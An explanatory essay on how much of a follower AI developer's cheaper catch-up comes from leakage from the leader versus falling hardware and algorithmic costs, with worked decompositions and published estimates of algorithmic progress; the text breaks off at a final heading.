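# Separating Imitation Advantage from Falling Costs in AI Catch-Up

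## What does it mean for a follower to catch up more cheaply?

A company usually pays less to reach an AI capability that another company has already reached. Suppose one developer, the leader, spends $100 million on a model, and a year later another, the follower, matches it for $10 million. A saving of that size is not unusual. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in rented computing, and that two years later the company Mosaic said it could get the same performance for a tenth of the price.

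The raw saving, ten in this example, is the leader's original cost divided by the follower's later cost. Some of it may come from leakage, meaning knowledge, model outputs or the model itself passing from the leader to the follower, lawfully or not. Anyone who started a year later would have had the rest, because chips got cheaper and methods improved in the meantime. This shared part is the common cost decline, the factor by which the cost would have fallen for an isolated entrant. An isolated entrant is a hypothetical developer that starts when the follower does, with the same money and chips but without the leakage. The imitation advantage is the raw saving divided by the common cost decline.

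### What the money buys

A language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step to improve the model's outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual order of work. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. In post-training, they refine the model with selected examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

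Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training a model takes. Its cost depends on hardware price-performance, the number of operations a dollar buys. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less training compute to reach a fixed capability, and both better methods and better data raise it. Pilz and colleagues combine price-performance and algorithmic efficiency in one model. An investment of *i* dollars buys *f<sub>h</sub>(i)* operations, which yield a performance of *f<sub>a</sub>(f<sub>h</sub>(i))*, and both functions improve with time.

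They cite an estimate that the price-performance of the relevant chips doubles about every two years. At that pace, waiting a year cuts the leader's $100 million cost to roughly $71 million. To get down to $10 million, the follower must also need about seven times fewer operations. That reduction is harder to explain, because it could come from the leader or from a better method that the whole field learned independently of the leader.

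One such reason is distillation, which in current usage means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that this is broader than the original sense, in which the student trains on the teacher's full probability distribution over possible outputs and not only on the final text. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it can't directly push the frontier forward, but it can help a developer catch up to it.

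### One training run or the whole effort

The $100 million and the $10 million have to measure the same thing, and quite often they don't. As Denain and Wu (2026) observe in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, people often use a model's training cost to mean the cost of the final training run, which produces the released model. Before that run, a developer pays for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, and models that are never released, and it also pays its researchers.

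Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to final training runs. Both figures are rough. The total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection, and the cost of the GPT-4.5 run is based on a guess that it used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips. Denain and Wu then found figures for two smaller Chinese developers in their stock-market filings. MiniMax spent 22.6% of its $141 million compute budget on final runs, and Z.ai spent 12.3% of its $216 million budget.

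Suppose the leader's $100 million in the example covers all its development compute, divided in the same proportions as OpenAI's spending. Its final run then cost about $10 million. If the follower's $10 million is also the price of a final run, the follower got no discount on the run, and the factor of ten comes entirely from comparing the leader's whole budget with the follower's final run. If we compare whole budgets instead, a follower with MiniMax's proportions would have spent about $44 million and one with Z.ai's about $81 million. The raw saving is then a factor of between 1.2 and 2.3, before considering leakage.

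A developer's whole budget also includes more than the cost of developing one model. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025: $4.1 billion for research and development compute, $2.7 billion for running models for customers, and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The cost of developing a model includes research salaries but not the cost of serving customers. A yearly budget pays for several models, some not yet released, and there is no obviously correct way to divide the cost of shared experiments among them.

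The compute used in a final training run can fall while the total used in development rises. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, because OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

Comparing the costs of final training runs is fair, but it misses a saving that may matter a great deal. A leader has to try many ideas to find the few that work at scale, while a follower that already knows which ones work can skip much of the search. This saving appears only when full development costs are compared, because the cost of the final run doesn't include the search.

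If followers skip the search, they should put a larger share of their compute into final runs than leaders do. In Denain and Wu's analysis, MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai, whose share is close to OpenAI's, doesn't clearly fit. MiniMax's figure also depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training might have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, though that is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. With three companies and wide error bars, the idea that followers save mainly on experiments is plausible but unproven.

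### How knowledge gets out

Leakage covers everything from reading a journal to burglary. The main routes are these:

- Leaders publish papers on their methods, though less freely than they did: Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 and almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.
- Some developers release a model's weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and nobody can recall them afterwards.
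- Researchers change employer and take what they know with them, for instance from OpenAI to the French company Mistral AI.
- Anyone with access to a model can collect its outputs and train on them; Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges with Claude in this way.
- Competitors or states may break in and steal the weights, or the trade secrets behind them.
- The bare news that something is possible tells everybody else where to dig.

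Just knowing that something is possible can help followers more than people tend to think. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed once one had. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through intermediate steps before it answers), several other developers had their own within months. In biology, a small academic team came close to matching DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with an average accuracy score of about 80 against AlphaFold 2's 90. The team knew little more than the outline of AlphaFold 2's design.

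Leaders also learn from followers through some of these routes. They read smaller rivals' papers and hire their staff, and a follower that releases its weights shares its improvements with the leader. This reduces how much a follower can catch up by learning from the leader.

### Judging "the same capability"

As the AlphaFold case shows, if the follower's model is a bit worse, the two costs are not for the same thing. This problem affects every estimate of the saving. Pilz and colleagues separate performance, a hard metric such as the error rate in predicting the next word, from capability, the problems a model can solve in the world. Performance is easy to hold fixed, but people care about capability, which in practice they judge by benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks).

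The measured lag between a leader and a follower, meaning the time between their reaching the same capability, can depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On its own suite, which it had fixed in advance and which included non-public tests, CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old, making the lag four times as long.

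| Test | Subject | Tasks public? | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | science questions | yes | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | contest mathematics | yes | 92% | 97% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing software faults | yes | 79% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | computer security | yes | 46% | 32% (estimated) |
| PortBench | translating programs between languages | no | 60% | 44% |
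| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract reasoning | no | 63% | 46% |

CAISI borrowed a method from school testing to combine such scores. The chance that a model with ability θ solves a task with difficulty δ is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Fitting this to the results of many models gives each one a single ability score. V4 got 800 and Opus 4.6 got 999. On CAISI's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so Opus 4.6 has about three times V4's odds on a given task, even though the two were on a par on the benchmarks DeepSeek selected.

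A follower may look much better on tests it chooses itself for several reasons. It may have trained on the test questions, which researchers call data contamination. It may have practised on similar questions until its score rose faster than the underlying skill. Or it may have reported only the tests on which it did well. CAISI's results do not show which of these happened, and part of the gap could reflect a real weakness in security work, since V4 also did badly on a public security test. The two software tests offer a somewhat better comparison because they cover roughly the same subject. V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 5 points on the public test and by 16 on the non-public one, PortBench. That looks like tuning, although PortBench could also just be harder.

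A similar gap appeared two months later. Z.ai placed the coding ability of its GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, and its overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. On three mathematics contests, GLM-5.2 and the leading American models all scored 95% or more. When every model scores near the maximum, a test can't show which is ahead, and a follower will seem to have caught up however far behind it is.

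Distillation may make this worse. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models are more likely to be "benchmaxxed", meaning good on a particular set of benchmarks but less good in general. It gives the example of OpenAI's "mini" models, which often do worse on tasks that require recalling many facts. If so, there is most reason to doubt the benchmark scores of the followers that rely most on a leader's outputs.

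If a follower has really matched an older model than it first appeared to, its imitation advantage is smaller for two reasons. First, its cost should be compared with that of the older model, which was probably lower because leaders' budgets have been growing very fast. Josh You (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At fourfold growth a year, comparing the follower with a leader's model from six months too late roughly doubles the leader's spending in the comparison. Second, the longer lag gives chips and methods more time to improve, so the common cost decline accounts for more of any remaining saving.

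### Why the split matters

A leader that worries about followers can guard its weights better, publish less, and cut off customers who harvest its outputs. These measures can reduce leakage, but they don't stop chipmakers from selling more operations per dollar or other researchers from finding a better training method on their own. In the opening example, if the common cost decline were a factor of two, perfect security would raise the follower's cost from $10 million to $50 million. If it were a factor of five, the cost would rise to only $20 million, which a determined company could probably still find.

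As a given level of performance gets cheaper, more developers can afford it, even if each one trains its own model from scratch. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They first assume that everyone benefits equally from the improvements, then concede that this is too simple because leaders keep some of their methods secret. This secrecy can slow part of the fall in costs for outsiders, at least until someone else comes up with the same methods.

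Where a capability is dangerous, the access effect limits what secrecy can achieve. The leader's head start then mainly provides time to prepare, and many of Pilz and colleagues' recommendations are about using that time well. They want leading developers to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results with governments, and they want controls on the physical inputs a malicious user would need. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, works just as well whether someone stole the model or trained it independently.

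## How can one saving be split into a shared part and a leaked part?

The definitions above amount to one equation:

raw saving = common cost decline × imitation advantage

This split is true by definition, but using it requires a figure for the common cost decline. Nobody can observe that figure directly because it describes a hypothetical developer, so researchers estimate it from the rates at which chips and methods have improved across the whole field.

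In the earlier example, the leader spends $100 million and the follower matches it a year later for $10 million. Both figures are assumed to be the cost of a final training run. If hardware price-performance rose by a factor of 1.3 over that year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3, the common cost decline is 1.3 × 3 = 3.9. Both rates are plausible, though the second is very uncertain. The isolated entrant would then pay $100 million ÷ 3.9, or about $25.6 million. The follower paid $10 million, so its imitation advantage is about 2.6.

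Attributing the whole tenfold saving to leakage sets the common cost decline to a factor of 1, which assumes that chips and methods did not improve for a year. A race model that makes this assumption will overestimate what secrecy can achieve.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that better methods help training runs of all sizes equally. In the terms of Pilz and colleagues' model, suppose that after *t* years a dollar buys *h<sup>t</sup>* times as many operations, and that better methods make each operation worth *a<sup>t</sup>* of the old ones. Performance then depends only on the product *h<sup>t</sup>* × *a<sup>t</sup>* × *i*, where *i* is the investment in dollars, so a developer that only wants to match the leader's old performance can divide its spending by (*h* × *a*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The assumption fails if a new method helps large training runs more than small ones, which *On the Origin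 of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds was true of the two most important changes between 2017 and 2023. In that case, *a* has to be the gain at the size of run in question, and an average over all sizes may be misleading.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) made this kind of division in *The Price of Progress*, for the price of running language models rather than training them. Among models with downloadable weights, the price of reaching a given score on a science test fell by a factor of 4.6 a year. They divided this by the fall in hardware costs and attributed the remaining factor of 3.2 to better algorithms. They took hardware costs to fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. But the estimate they cite is for performance per dollar *rising* by 30%, a factor of only 1.3, which would leave 3.5. This mistake is harmless here but easy to make.

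### Why the percentage depends on the method

It's tempting to ask what percentage of the $90 million saving is due to leakage. Unfortunately there are at least four defensible answers.

If we apply the trend first, cheaper chips and better methods cut the cost from $100 million to $25.6 million, and leakage then cuts it to $10 million. We therefore credit leakage with $15.6 million, or 17% of the saving. If we apply leakage first, dividing $100 million by 2.56 gives $39 million, so we credit leakage with $61 million, or 68% of the saving, and the trend with only the remaining $29 million.

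Both calculations use the same facts. The trend alone would have saved $74.4 million and leakage alone $61 million. Together these come to $135.4 million, which is $45.4 million more than the actual saving. The two overlap because each reduces the bill to which the other applies, and the whole overlap is credited to whichever is counted first.

People who analyse forecasts face the same problem. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) gives the example of a firm that expects to sell 16 units at $2 but sells 10 at $1, leaving revenue $22 below forecast. If the price is corrected first, price accounts for $16 of the gap and volume for $6, but if the volume is corrected first, volume accounts for $12 and price for $10. Even which error was bigger therefore depends on the order of correction.

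The two orders answer different questions, and neither is quite the "real" sequence of events in AI catch-up. Applying the trend first compares the follower with the isolated entrant, both working at the later date, and shows that the follower would have had to spend $15.6 million more if nothing had leaked. Applying leakage first describes a follower with the leader's secrets but last year's chips and methods, and shows that leakage would save $61 million if nothing else had improved. The first comparison is more relevant to most decisions about security, but expressing it as 17% of the saving makes leakage sound minor, when removing it would multiply the follower's bill by 2.6.

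Two other methods avoid choosing an order. The first uses logarithms, which turn a product into a sum and so remove the overlap. Leakage's share is then ln 2.56 ÷ ln 10, or 41%. The second, the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Leakage's contribution is then the average of $15.6 million and $61 million, which is $38.3 million, or about 43% of the saving. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) explains that this is the only method that makes the contributions add up to the total, ignores the order, gives nothing to a factor that has no effect, and is linear in the outcome being divided.

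The near agreement between 41% and 43% is only limited reassurance, because the two methods can differ more in other cases. If the raw saving were a factor of 1,000 and leakage contributed a factor of 10, the logarithmic share would be 33% and the Shapley share about 45%. The Shapley value also hides how far apart the results from the two orders were, because it averages them. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026), a paper on how statisticians account for differences between groups, raises this objection. A Shapley share of 43% could be the average of 17% and 68%, or of 42% and 44%.

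The imitation advantage itself is a safer figure to report than any of these shares. Suppose the lag is two years instead of one, and leakage still cuts the follower's cost by a factor of 2.56. The common cost decline is now 3.9 × 3.9, or 15.2, so the isolated entrant pays $6.6 million and the follower $2.6 million. Leakage's share of the saving falls from 17% to 4% with the trend counted first, and from 41% to 26% in logarithms, only because the trend had longer to run. The factor stays at 2.56 and doesn't depend on the order in which the two effects are counted. It also converts easily into dollars, given the follower's actual cost.

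### How much the assumed rates matter

Reporting a factor doesn't help if the estimate of the common cost decline is wrong, and the weakest part of that estimate is the rate of algorithmic progress. The table varies that rate while keeping the tenfold saving and the one-year lag fixed. Every column uses a hardware improvement of 1.3 times a year except the last, which uses 1.49, the current rate in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

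| Algorithmic gain per year | Common cost decline | Isolated entrant pays | Imitation advantage | Leakage share (logarithmic) | Imitation advantage with faster hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.6 | $38.5m | 3.8 | 59% | 3.4 |
| 2.7× | 3.5 | $28.5m | 2.8 | 45% | 2.5 |
| 3× | 3.9 | $25.6m | 2.6 | 41% | 2.2 |
| 6× | 7.8 | $12.8m | 1.3 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 10× | 13 | $7.7m | 0.77 | below zero | 0.67 |

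As the rate rises from 2.7 to 6, the share due to leakage falls from 45% to 11%, and both rates are well within the range of published estimates. Two people who agree on every fact about the leader and the follower could therefore still disagree, because leakage is nearly as important as everything else combined at the lower rate and a minor factor at the higher one.

Uncertainty about hardware matters much less than uncertainty about algorithms. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 36% to 66% a year for the growth in performance per dollar. With algorithms at 3×, that range moves the imitation advantage only between 2.5 and 2.0. For algorithms, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. With hardware at 1.3×, the imitation advantage could then be anything from 3.8 to 0.15.

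Taken literally, a figure below 1 means the follower paid more than a developer that had learned nothing from the leader would have. Leakage is unlikely to have raised its costs, because a developer can ignore what it learns. More probably, one of the inputs is wrong. The assumed trend may be too fast for this capability or this year. The leader may have been unusually efficient for its time, which leaves less room for a saving. Or the follower may have wasted compute, or paid more for worse chips. Errors in the opposite direction can just as easily push the result above 1. An analyst who gets 0.77 will recheck the inputs, but a result of 2.6 looks like leakage and so probably gets less scrutiny than it should.

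Ordinary variation between models is large enough to produce either result. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the training compute of 809 language models with their scores on a broad benchmark. Among ten major developers, after adjusting for each model's compute, developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile still turned compute into performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If the logarithm of efficiency is roughly normally distributed, two models picked at random would differ in efficiency by more than a factor of 2.6 almost two times in three, even with no leakage between them. Leading models may vary less than this, and some of the spread is surely measurement error. Still, comparing one leader with one follower can't establish much. An average over many such pairs would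 be more informative, provided that the followers aren't all unusually efficient for some other reason.

The estimate also has a bias that more data wouldn't remove, because the trend that researchers measure already includes some leakage. Epoch AI points out that studies usually count the compute used to train a distilled model but not its teacher, so distillation shows up as a gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues likewise include distillation in algorithmic progress, whereas Mertens and colleagues put teacher models under developer-specific technology. Dividing by a trend that includes leakage removes part of the leakage we want to measure, and so understates the imitation advantage. If a measured gain of 3× would have been only 2.5× without distillation, the imitation advantage in the example would be 3.1 rather than 2.6.

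### The lag enters as an exponent

The common cost decline builds up over time like compound interest, so for a lag of *t* years:

imitation advantage = raw saving ÷ (*h* × *a*)<sup>*t*</sup>

At a factor of 3.9 a year, the shared decline in costs is about 2.0 over six months (the square root of 3.9) and about 1.6 over four months (the cube root). Four months is a realistic lag because Epoch AI finds that the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed models by that much on average since January 2026. If a follower achieved a tenfold saving within four months, the trend would explain a factor of 1.6, leaving a factor of 6.4 to leakage or to something peculiar to the two developers. After about 20 months, the trend would explain the whole tenfold saving.

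An error in the lag can therefore change the estimated imitation advantage a lot. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has two measured lags, two months and eight months. For a hypothetical tenfold saving, the two-month lag implies an imitation advantage of 8.0 and the eight-month lag implies 4.0, before any correction to the leader's cost.

Yearly rates are also less reliable for short lags, because they are averages and progress is uneven. Epoch AI found that the performance a dollar buys grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Over four months, that's a gain of 2% in the slow period and 26% in the fast one.

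Converting a saving over a short lag into a yearly rate can give absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that this works out to an efficiency gain of 5<sup>12</sup> times a year, or about 244 million. Methods didn't improve at that rate. The two companies differed in how efficiently they trained their models, and a month of general progress could explain almost none of that difference.

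### Isolated from what?

The isolated entrant goes without "the leakage in question", a phrase that is still undefined. There are at least four versions of this entrant, each with access to less than the one before. In the table, only the $25.6 million comes from the worked example. The other costs are invented to show the pattern.

| The isolated entrant does without | Question it answers | It pays | Common cost decline | Imitation advantage | Leakage share (logarithmic) |
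|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft and breach of terms | What would full enforcement of laws and contracts change? | $12m | 8.3 | 1.2 | 8% |
| Also the leader's outputs | What if nobody could train on the leader's models? | $25.6m | 3.9 | 2.6 | 41% |
| Also its papers and former staff | What if the leader kept everything secret? | $40m | 2.5 | 4.0 | 60% |
| Also the leader's existence | What did going first do for everyone else? | $60m | 1.7 | 6.0 | 78% |

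An entrant that gives up only theft and breach of terms can still download any weights the leader has released, train on outputs the leader's terms allow it to use, read the papers and hire people. This entrant is the right comparison for a court or a company deciding whether to sue, because it isolates the part of the saving that somebody obtained improperly.

If we also remove the leader's outputs and any weights it has released, we can see what a leader could gain by keeping its best models to itself, though it would lose the revenue from them.

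If we also exclude the papers and former staff, we are comparing against total secrecy, which no leader has achieved and which would probably slow the leader down as well. Even then, the entrant knows that the capability exists, so it can persuade investors that the goal is reachable and won't give up too early on an approach that looks unpromising.

Removing the leader altogether takes away that knowledge. This version is relevant to whether, and by how much, everyone else would have been delayed if the leader had never built the system. It is by far the hardest to estimate because other developers' methods partly grew out of the leader's work, so removing the leader also removes some of the common cost decline.

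The leakage share grows down the list because each entrant has all the help the next one has, plus some more. An entrant could always ignore the extra help, so removing it should either raise the cost of reaching the capability or leave it unchanged. A higher cost for the isolated entrant means a smaller common cost decline, and because the raw saving is still tenfold, more of it counts as leakage. Two people who disagree only about what leakage covers can therefore put it at 8% and 78%.

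A measured trend in algorithmic efficiency best matches the entrant that lacks only the leader's outputs and anything obtained improperly. The trend includes every method the field has adopted, whoever invented it, so it doesn't isolate what the leader's own papers contributed. The match is imperfect because the trend also includes some distillation.

The increase from one row to the next also depends on the order of the losses, so it isn't a fixed value for whatever the follower lost. In the table, losing papers and former staff raises the cost from $25.6 million to $40 million, a factor of 1.6. But the routes partly substitute for one another, and a follower that has already lost access to the leader's outputs may depend on the leader's papers. If it had lost the papers and staff first, while it could still train on the outputs, its cost might have risen very little.

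## How fast does the cost of a fixed capability fall over time?

The worked example assumed that chips improve by a factor of 1.3 a year and methods by a factor of 3. We can check rates like these against actual training costs for an older and simpler capability, recognising what is in a photograph. Pilz and colleagues report that training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The cost fell by a factor of at least 200 in four years, or about 3.8 a year.

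Researchers had measured the effects of better chips and better methods separately. Chips' price-performance doubled every two years, which accounts for a factor of 4. Better methods halved the compute needed for 93% accuracy every nine months, which accounts for a factor of about 40. Multiplying the two gives a factor of about 160, fairly close to the actual fall, most of which came from better methods.

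### Why a leader can stay ahead while costs fall

As costs fall, poorer developers can reach a given capability, and a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model every year. Pilz and colleagues call this second result the performance effect.

Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each new model, a smaller rival spends $10 million, and costs fall by a factor of 3.9 a year for both. After about 20 months, the rival can buy for $10 million what the leader bought for $100 million at the start. But the leader can also buy ten times as much for $100 million by then, so the rival is still a factor of ten behind. In practice, leaders also raise their budgets. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year. At that pace, the leader would be spending about $800 million after 20 months, 80 times as much as a rival whose budget hadn't changed.

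A follower that matches an old model for a tenth of the price hasn't necessarily narrowed its gap with the frontier. The access effect alone can produce that saving, even while the gap grows.

Pilz and colleagues describe an exception for tasks with a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer buys any useful improvement, and smaller developers catch up. The opposite can happen where models compete directly, as in financial trading, because even a slight edge in performance may win most of the profit.

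### Chips

The best current estimate, from Epoch AI, is that hardware performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Epoch AI's older estimate, which the worked example used, was 30%.

Epoch AI got the new figure by estimating how many of each of 24 types of AI chip were sold in every quarter from 2023 to 2025. It divided their total computing performance by what the buyers paid in constant 2025 dollars, and fitted an exponential trend to the 12 quarterly results. Chips that sell in large numbers therefore count for more. A comparison over a longer period gives much the same rate. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 but is roughly 200 times as powerful, a gain of 37 times per dollar, or about 1.5 times a year over nine years.

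Training bills are usually in the dollars of their own year, so inflation affects comparisons between them. Without adjusting for inflation, the growth rate is 45%. Prices also depend on the buyer. Google's TPU v6e delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's H100, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's margin.

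All these figures use the peak performance on the specification sheet, and real training runs reach only part of it. They also leave out the savings from shorter number formats. Chips can do more operations per second when each number has fewer digits, and developers have gradually moved to shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) holds the format fixed at 32 bits so that old and new chips are comparable. Epoch AI multiplies operations by the number of bits, so halving the length and doubling the speed leaves a chip's score unchanged. A developer who makes that switch still pays less, and Pilz and colleagues note that specialised formats of this kind have raised price-performance by up to a factor of ten.

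### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually take the growth in AI capability, subtract the part explained by more training compute, and call the remainder algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the growth in output that more labour and capital do not explain.

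Besides better algorithms, this remainder includes better data, practice on benchmark-like questions and the distillation mentioned earlier.

To estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls, researchers need each model's training compute, some measure of its capability, and its release date. Epoch AI describes two ways of using these data. The simpler one is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and measure how fast the required compute fell. This usually leaves only a handful of models per level. The other is to fit all the models at once with an equation that relates capability to compute and time. This makes better use of scarce data, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the equation describes the real relationship.

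The best-known estimate comes from the 2024 paper *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* by Anson Ho and others, which relied mainly on an equation. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the pre-training compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, according to Tadepalli's summary in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). That is a factor of 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to a factor of 1.8 to 6.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study.

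That interval was probably too narrow. With updated data, it runs from 1.5 to 64. The equation also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho, writing for Epoch AI in 2026, called "clearly false". According to one critic, Parker Whitfill, correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by up to a factor of nine.

### The Rosetta Stone estimates

Most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so it's hard to follow progress on any one of them for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into a single capability scale, using a curve much like CAISI's but fitting it to average scores and not to individual tasks. On this scale GPT-4 gets 1.60 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then related a model's capability *C* to its training compute *F*:

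*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the amount of capability that extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the model's methods and data. The estimate takes two steps:

1. Find *k* by comparing models of different sizes that one developer trained with the same recipe, so that *b* is the same for all of them. Only three families had enough data, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, and their average *k* was 0.168.
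2. Use this *k* to work out *b* for every model, and measure how fast *b* rises among the most capable ones. It rose by 0.297 a year. If *b* rises by that much, a developer can reach the same *C* with log *F* lower by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, which means dividing compute by exp(1.77), or about 6.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 a year. On these figures, slightly more than half of that rise came from better methods and data, and the rest came from bigger training runs.

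This industry-wide rate depends heavily on *k*, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Ho and colleagues estimate *k* from how capability rose with compute in 12 models from one company. With the same yearly rise in *b*, a *k* of 0.20 (from LLaMA 2) gives a factor of 4.4 a year and a *k* of 0.12 (from LLaMA 3.1) gives 12. The rise in *b* also changes with *k*, and when they recalculate everything for each family, they get 4 for LLaMA 2 and 20 for LLaMA 3.1. Including the statistical uncertainty, the range is 1 to 50. They are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no good reason to exclude it.

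Other reasonable choices give different rates. Estimating *k* from all models together lowers the rate to 2.7. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so we attribute some of the methods' effect to compute. A plain regression of capability on compute and release date gives 20. Looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute gives rates from 2 to 400, with a median around 10.

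The central estimate of 6 leaves out models that Ho and colleagues knew to be distilled. Including them should make progress look faster, because their teachers' compute isn't counted, but the estimate fell to about 5. The difference may be only rounding, since the rounded inputs they publish for this version, 0.3 and 0.1625, would give 6.3.

Comparing the measured trend with and without distilled models is a poor test of how much leakage it contains, and distillation may still contribute to the trend. Developers often don't disclose distillation, so some of the models counted as undistilled may be distilled too. Ho and colleagues suspect that OpenAI distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. The estimate also follows the most capable models, and many distilled models are cheaper, weaker versions of these, so adding them can't change it much. Distillation also isn't leakage when a company distils its own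 large model into a small one, because the company receives nothing from a rival.

### Estimates from 2026

Ho's best guess in the 2026 Epoch AI essay, a factor of 10 a year, also covers post-training, which earlier studies mostly missed. Early reasoning models alone seem to have produced a tenfold gain on some science and mathematics tests.

Ho also gives a reason to doubt the number. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a factor of 10 a year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient, but the two designs don't look that different. Some methods may help more in larger training runs, which would explain part of the gain. Better data probably explains another part, especially data generated by other models. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using about 3% of the teacher's training compute. A few examples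 like that could account for a lot of "algorithmic progress" even if nobody had found a better algorithm.

The highest recent estimate is a 60-fold fall per year in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The estimate uses only the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and averages over the levels with subjective weights. At that rate, the compute requirement halves about every two months.

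A "catch-up" rate may already include the imitation advantage, so it may not be the rate we need for followers, despite its name. The models that reach an existing capability most cheaply are also the most likely to have learned from a stronger model. In the worked example, using 60 for methods and 1.3 for chips would give an imitation advantage of only 0.13, which is hard to believe.

Other evidence suggests much slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate performance limits on six benchmarks. Each limit is nearly the best score that developers achieve with a given amount of pre-training compute. Limits fitted to earlier models still held for later ones on four of the six benchmarks, but the limit for mathematical reasoning kept rising.

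Taken at face value, this means that the best developers' models scored hardly any higher on four benchmarks than before for a given amount of pre-training compute. This doesn't necessarily contradict the faster estimates. A limit that describes the best models wouldn't move if average developers were merely catching up with best practice, and progress may have been faster in mathematics, where developers have done a lot of post-training. But it is a reason to be wary of applying one rate to every capability.

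### Prices that users pay

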